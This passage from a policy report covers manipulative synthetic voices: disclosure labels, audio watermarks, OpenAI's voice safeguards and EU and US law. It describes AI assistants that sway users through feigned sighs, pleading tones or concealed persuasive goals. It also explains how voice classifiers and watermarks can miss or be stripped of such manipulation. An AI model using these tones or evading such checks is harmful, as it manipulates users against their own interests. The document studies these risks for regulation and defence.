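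Review boards at Yale and Columbia reviewed Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of hidden persuasion and classed the study as exempt, a category that American universities use for low-risk research. Building someone's attachment to a voice for two months and then exploiting it would be harder to justify. A cautious test would keep the stakes small, pay everyone the full bonus whatever they decided, exclude children and people in distress, and let anyone stop without losing their payment. If it used a real person's likeness, the researchers should tell participants that the person isn't involved, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did with their avatars of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson.

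Privacy can conflict with thorough analysis. Hamada and Gu's software never opens the participant's microphone and doesn't automatically save the conversation, which protects participants but leaves researchers with nothing to grade. Saving only the assistant's audio would be a reasonable compromise, although its replies may repeat personal details. Researchers can't ethically recreate a parent's panic at a call in their child's cloned voice, so evidence about the most harmful cases will have to come from complaints, fraud investigations and recordings of real calls.

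## Disclosure, product limits and law

Companies and governments have adopted safeguards against manipulative voices and faces without waiting for experiments this large, but few of the safeguards deal with tone. In the savings example, a notice could disclose to the listener that the worried voice is synthetic, and a filter could stop it from imitating her sister, but the voice could still sound worried.

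### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Labelling a written message as AI-generated has little effect on how much it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the result by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it.

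Some earlier studies seem to contradict this, but they measured what people thought of the messages, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people thought less of vaccine messages and policy arguments when these carried an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that relied on facts and expert endorsement, which may convince people whoever supplies them. They expect a label to matter more for appeals that sound human and personal, as an expressive voice does.

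There is much less evidence on spoken notices, but one field experiment tested them in sales calls. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported on more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received calls from either human workers or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when customers were not told it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

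Customers could hang up, and those who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it. Some of the lost sales therefore probably came from people who never listened to the offer, whereas participants in a survey experiment have to read the message. The calls also took place before most people had spoken to a fluent AI voice, so the same notice might put off fewer customers today.

Disclosing a chatbot's goal may reduce its influence more than disclosing that it is an AI. In a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults typed to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It moved opinions by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent AI label. The shift was 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position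 it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

The label failed largely because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The instructions told people something new, and those who read them argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it, so companies have little reason to publish such a notice voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice only as a whole, so they can't say which part worked.

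Warning people that a speaker intends to persuade them may protect them less against tone of voice than against arguments. Van Zant and Berger's warnings didn't measurably weaken the effect of tone, and when Wei and colleagues disclosed hidden sensing, the sensing's effect on opinions didn't clearly change. Listeners who know that an assistant wants to sell them something can look for flaws in its reasons, but they can't rebut a sigh in the same way.

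Warnings about flattery had a similar weakness. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels describing an AI system as sycophantic slightly lowered people's trust in it (d = −0.11 to −0.18) but had limited effect on whether they accepted its advice. People felt just as understood and cared for with the labels as without them.

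Disclosure labels can even help fraudsters who don't use them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items made unlabelled ones seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. If every legitimate company disclosed its synthetic voices, an undisclosed cloned voice might sound more genuine than it does now.

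### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a pattern of small changes to a recording that people can't hear but software can detect. A platform could use it to flag a synthetic clip, and an investigator could use it to trace one. The watermark doesn't help someone who gets a call imitating her sister's voice unless her phone checks for it during the call.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content generally requires developers to combine several layers of marking, which could include a watermark, signed information stored in the file, and a fingerprint that can later be matched against the developer's records. Information stored in the file is lost when someone plays the audio over a phone line, and a watermark may not survive compression or deliberate editing. In 2025, Yizhu Wen and colleagues reproduced nine audio watermarking schemes and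 found that none withstood every distortion they tried. People who run an open model on their own computer may also be able to remove the marking step.

Even a perfect watermark only identifies the source. The calm and the frightened reading of the savings advice would carry the same mark.

### Limits built into products

OpenAI has documented several limits on its voice products. The first four in the table date from GPT-4o in 2024, and the last from GPT-Live.

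| Limit | How it works | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices | The model may speak only in voices that OpenAI made with actors | None separately |
| Voice classifier | Software compares the output with the chosen voice during speech and blocks a mismatch | Caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests; 4% to 5% of its alarms were false |
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that it would decline in text | Safe answers scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio |
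| Transcript filter | Software looks for prohibited content in the words of the conversation | None separately |
| Live monitoring | Software checks both sides of the call and can steer or interrupt the reply, play a safety message or end the call | None |

The classifier dealt with a fault seen in rare cases during testing, when GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the classifier was good at catching this, but it checks only whose voice is speaking, so it would not flag an approved voice that took on a pleading tone. A closed list of preset voices also no longer covers everything OpenAI sells, because developers can now create their own.

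The refusal scores are encouraging for prohibited content and show that text training can carry over well to speech. But OpenAI converted written tests into synthetic speech and then graded transcripts of the replies. It acknowledged that the synthetic speech might not represent users' intonation or background noise, and that transcripts could miss properties of the model's own audio.

Live monitoring matters more in speech than in text because listeners hear a sentence before anyone can delete it. OpenAI designed GPT-Live's checks to be on par with those for its text models. The company gives no figures for how often the checks correctly interrupt a reply or cut off a harmless one, and doesn't specify whether they analyse the sound or only the words.

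OpenAI blocked GPT-4o from answering spoken requests for erotic or violent content, reasoning that such content can be more evocative aloud. It also trained the model not to guess a speaker's intelligence, personality or politics from their voice, but did not include emotion in its list of forbidden guesses. Neither safety document limits how tender, sad or flirtatious an approved voice may sound. Such a limit is so far only a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce manipulation.

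A cap on only the most effusive voices would probably miss the ones that create the most attachment, since the warmest model in Kirk and colleagues' text experiment wasn't the one people became most attached to. Removing all emotion from assistants' voices would make them worse at calming a frightened caller. A narrower rule could require a neutral tone only when an assistant asks for money or a signature, or answers a goodbye. Developers could test that rule with matched recordings before adopting it.

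### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of voices and faces and requires disclosure for others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text after this year's changes, which moved some of its dates.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Harmful manipulation, and exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | 2 February 2025 |
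| Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1), (3) and (4) | Telling people about AI systems they talk to, emotion recognition and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Article 5(1)(ba) | Sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
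| High-risk rules | Further duties for permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the new ban on sexual deepfakes includes audio. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the ban on manipulation applies only when several conditions hold together. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

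Recital 29, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists imperceptible audio, image and video stimuli as examples of subliminal techniques. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 add stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A slight change in the speed at which a voice says "Accept" might qualify as subliminal. An audible sob would not, but it could still count as a manipulative technique, because the recital also covers influence that people notice but can't resist.

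The word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether the EU AI Act's ban covers a model that picked up a pleading tone in training without anyone choosing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. The text lends support to that reading, since it covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. For most voices, the requirement of significant harm will be a greater obstacle to applying the ban.

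The limits on emotion recognition also leave gaps. The Act bans employers from using software to infer that their call-centre staff are angry, but the ban doesn't protect customers. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the definition doesn't cover guessing someone's mood from typed words. Another recital excludes detecting a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses that to infer an emotion. A speech-to-speech model that responds to a tremor in someone's voice without labelling it could therefore be hard to classify.

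Companies that lawfully use emotion recognition on customers must tell them. The AI Act does not require companies to explain why they use it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but data protection law generally requires them to state a purpose.

In July, the European Commission adopted detailed *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which cover AI systems that talk to people. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* explains how the guidelines apply to voices. A telephone system can meet the duty to disclose that it is AI with a spoken statement at the start, but calling itself an "assistant" is not enough. AI companions and systems that give financial advice will probably have to repeat the notice. A realistic voice can count as a deepfake even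 if it doesn't imitate a specific person, and anyone who uses such a voice professionally must disclose it in a form people can see or hear. Private individuals who make deepfakes for personal purposes are exempt.

Nearly all of these duties concern disclosing what a system is, and in text, that kind of notice did not change persuasion. Under the guidance, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for, which comes closer to revealing intent. If a voice recommended moving savings, it would be more useful to know that it worked for the bank receiving them than to know that it was synthetic.

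A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce that risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list of severe risks, but it signed the code, so it must still consider manipulation for the models the code covers. The code focuses on manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That wording fits a political campaign better than an AI companion that presses one lonely user to stay. A small voice model may also fall outside the code, because the EU AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the European Commission can add other models.

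### American rules on calls, companions and voices

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Businesses therefore generally need a person's consent before calling with one, and written consent for marketing calls. The ruling restricts whom businesses may call with an AI voice, but not how the voice may sound once someone has agreed. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of that law, so a court could disagree with the ruling.

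California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and they must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. By default, users known to be children get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Before passing the law, legislators removed a provision against reward tactics that encourage people to keep talking. New York requires a spoken or written notice at the start of a companion conversation and every three hours during it. Neither law directly limits how warm a companion's voice may be or what it may do when its user says goodbye.

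Other state laws protect people whose voices have been copied. Tennessee extended its likeness protections to simulated voices in 2024, so a singer can sue over a clone, but the law doesn't help a fan who believed the clone was real. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but audio advertisements are exempt.

### A shopping assistant that sounds disappointed

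Suppose a shop's voice assistant in the EU offers a customer a €30 warranty on a kettle. When she declines, it says "No problem, I'll leave it out" with a small sigh and a falling voice, and she changes her mind. Nothing is wrong with the words, but the sigh and tone convey disappointment that the assistant does not have.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| AI Act, notice of AI interaction | The assistant must identify itself as AI, and may then sigh |
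| AI Act, emotion recognition | No duty unless it infers her mood from her voice or face |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Probably lawful, because €30 is not significant harm |
| EU consumer law | Unlawful if the sigh is misleading or aggressive and would change an average consumer's decision |
| California's companion law, if she lived there | Does not apply to a bot used only for customer service |

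The result under the ban could change if the assistant sold unsuitable investments or targeted people in debt. The ban's wording also includes harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that thousands of €30 losses add up. But under the recital on manipulative techniques, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Defenders of existing law would say that the case belongs under consumer protection, which has no threshold of significant harm. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies to any method of selling. It covers presentation that deceives people even when every stated fact is correct, and false disappointment fits that description. An AI label wouldn't excuse the practice, since Gleiss Lutz notes that correctly labelled content can still be unfair. On this view, a special law on tone would be too vague, because human salespeople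 also sigh and inspectors would have to tell a manipulative sigh from a polite one.

Critics can reply that the directive's clearest prohibitions concern statements. It always forbids a trader from explicitly telling consumers that his job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, but a sigh can convey something similar without saying it. It also forbids falsely stating that an offer will end very soon, but an urgent voice only implies this. The sigh and the urgent voice then fall under the general tests, which require an authority to show that the delivery would probably change an average consumer's decision.

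A small effect on customers' decisions is difficult to prove. In an invented example, 10% of customers accept a warranty after an AI assistant replies neutrally, and 12% accept after it sighs. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 3,800 customers for each version. A large retailer could run the comparison in days, and over a million offers the sigh would bring in 20,000 extra sales worth €600,000. No single customer could tell whether the sigh had caused her purchase. If the assistant chose a different tone for each person, there might be no single practice to test on an average consumer.

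The defenders are probably right that the law already covers the sigh, but few authorities could prove a case, as the critics point out. European consumer authorities can demand a company's internal documents, which might contain the evidence if a retailer had tested the sigh. But consumer law doesn't require retailers to run such tests or to keep recordings of what customers heard. A duty to keep the audio, the style instructions and any test results would address that weakness more directly than another ban or label.
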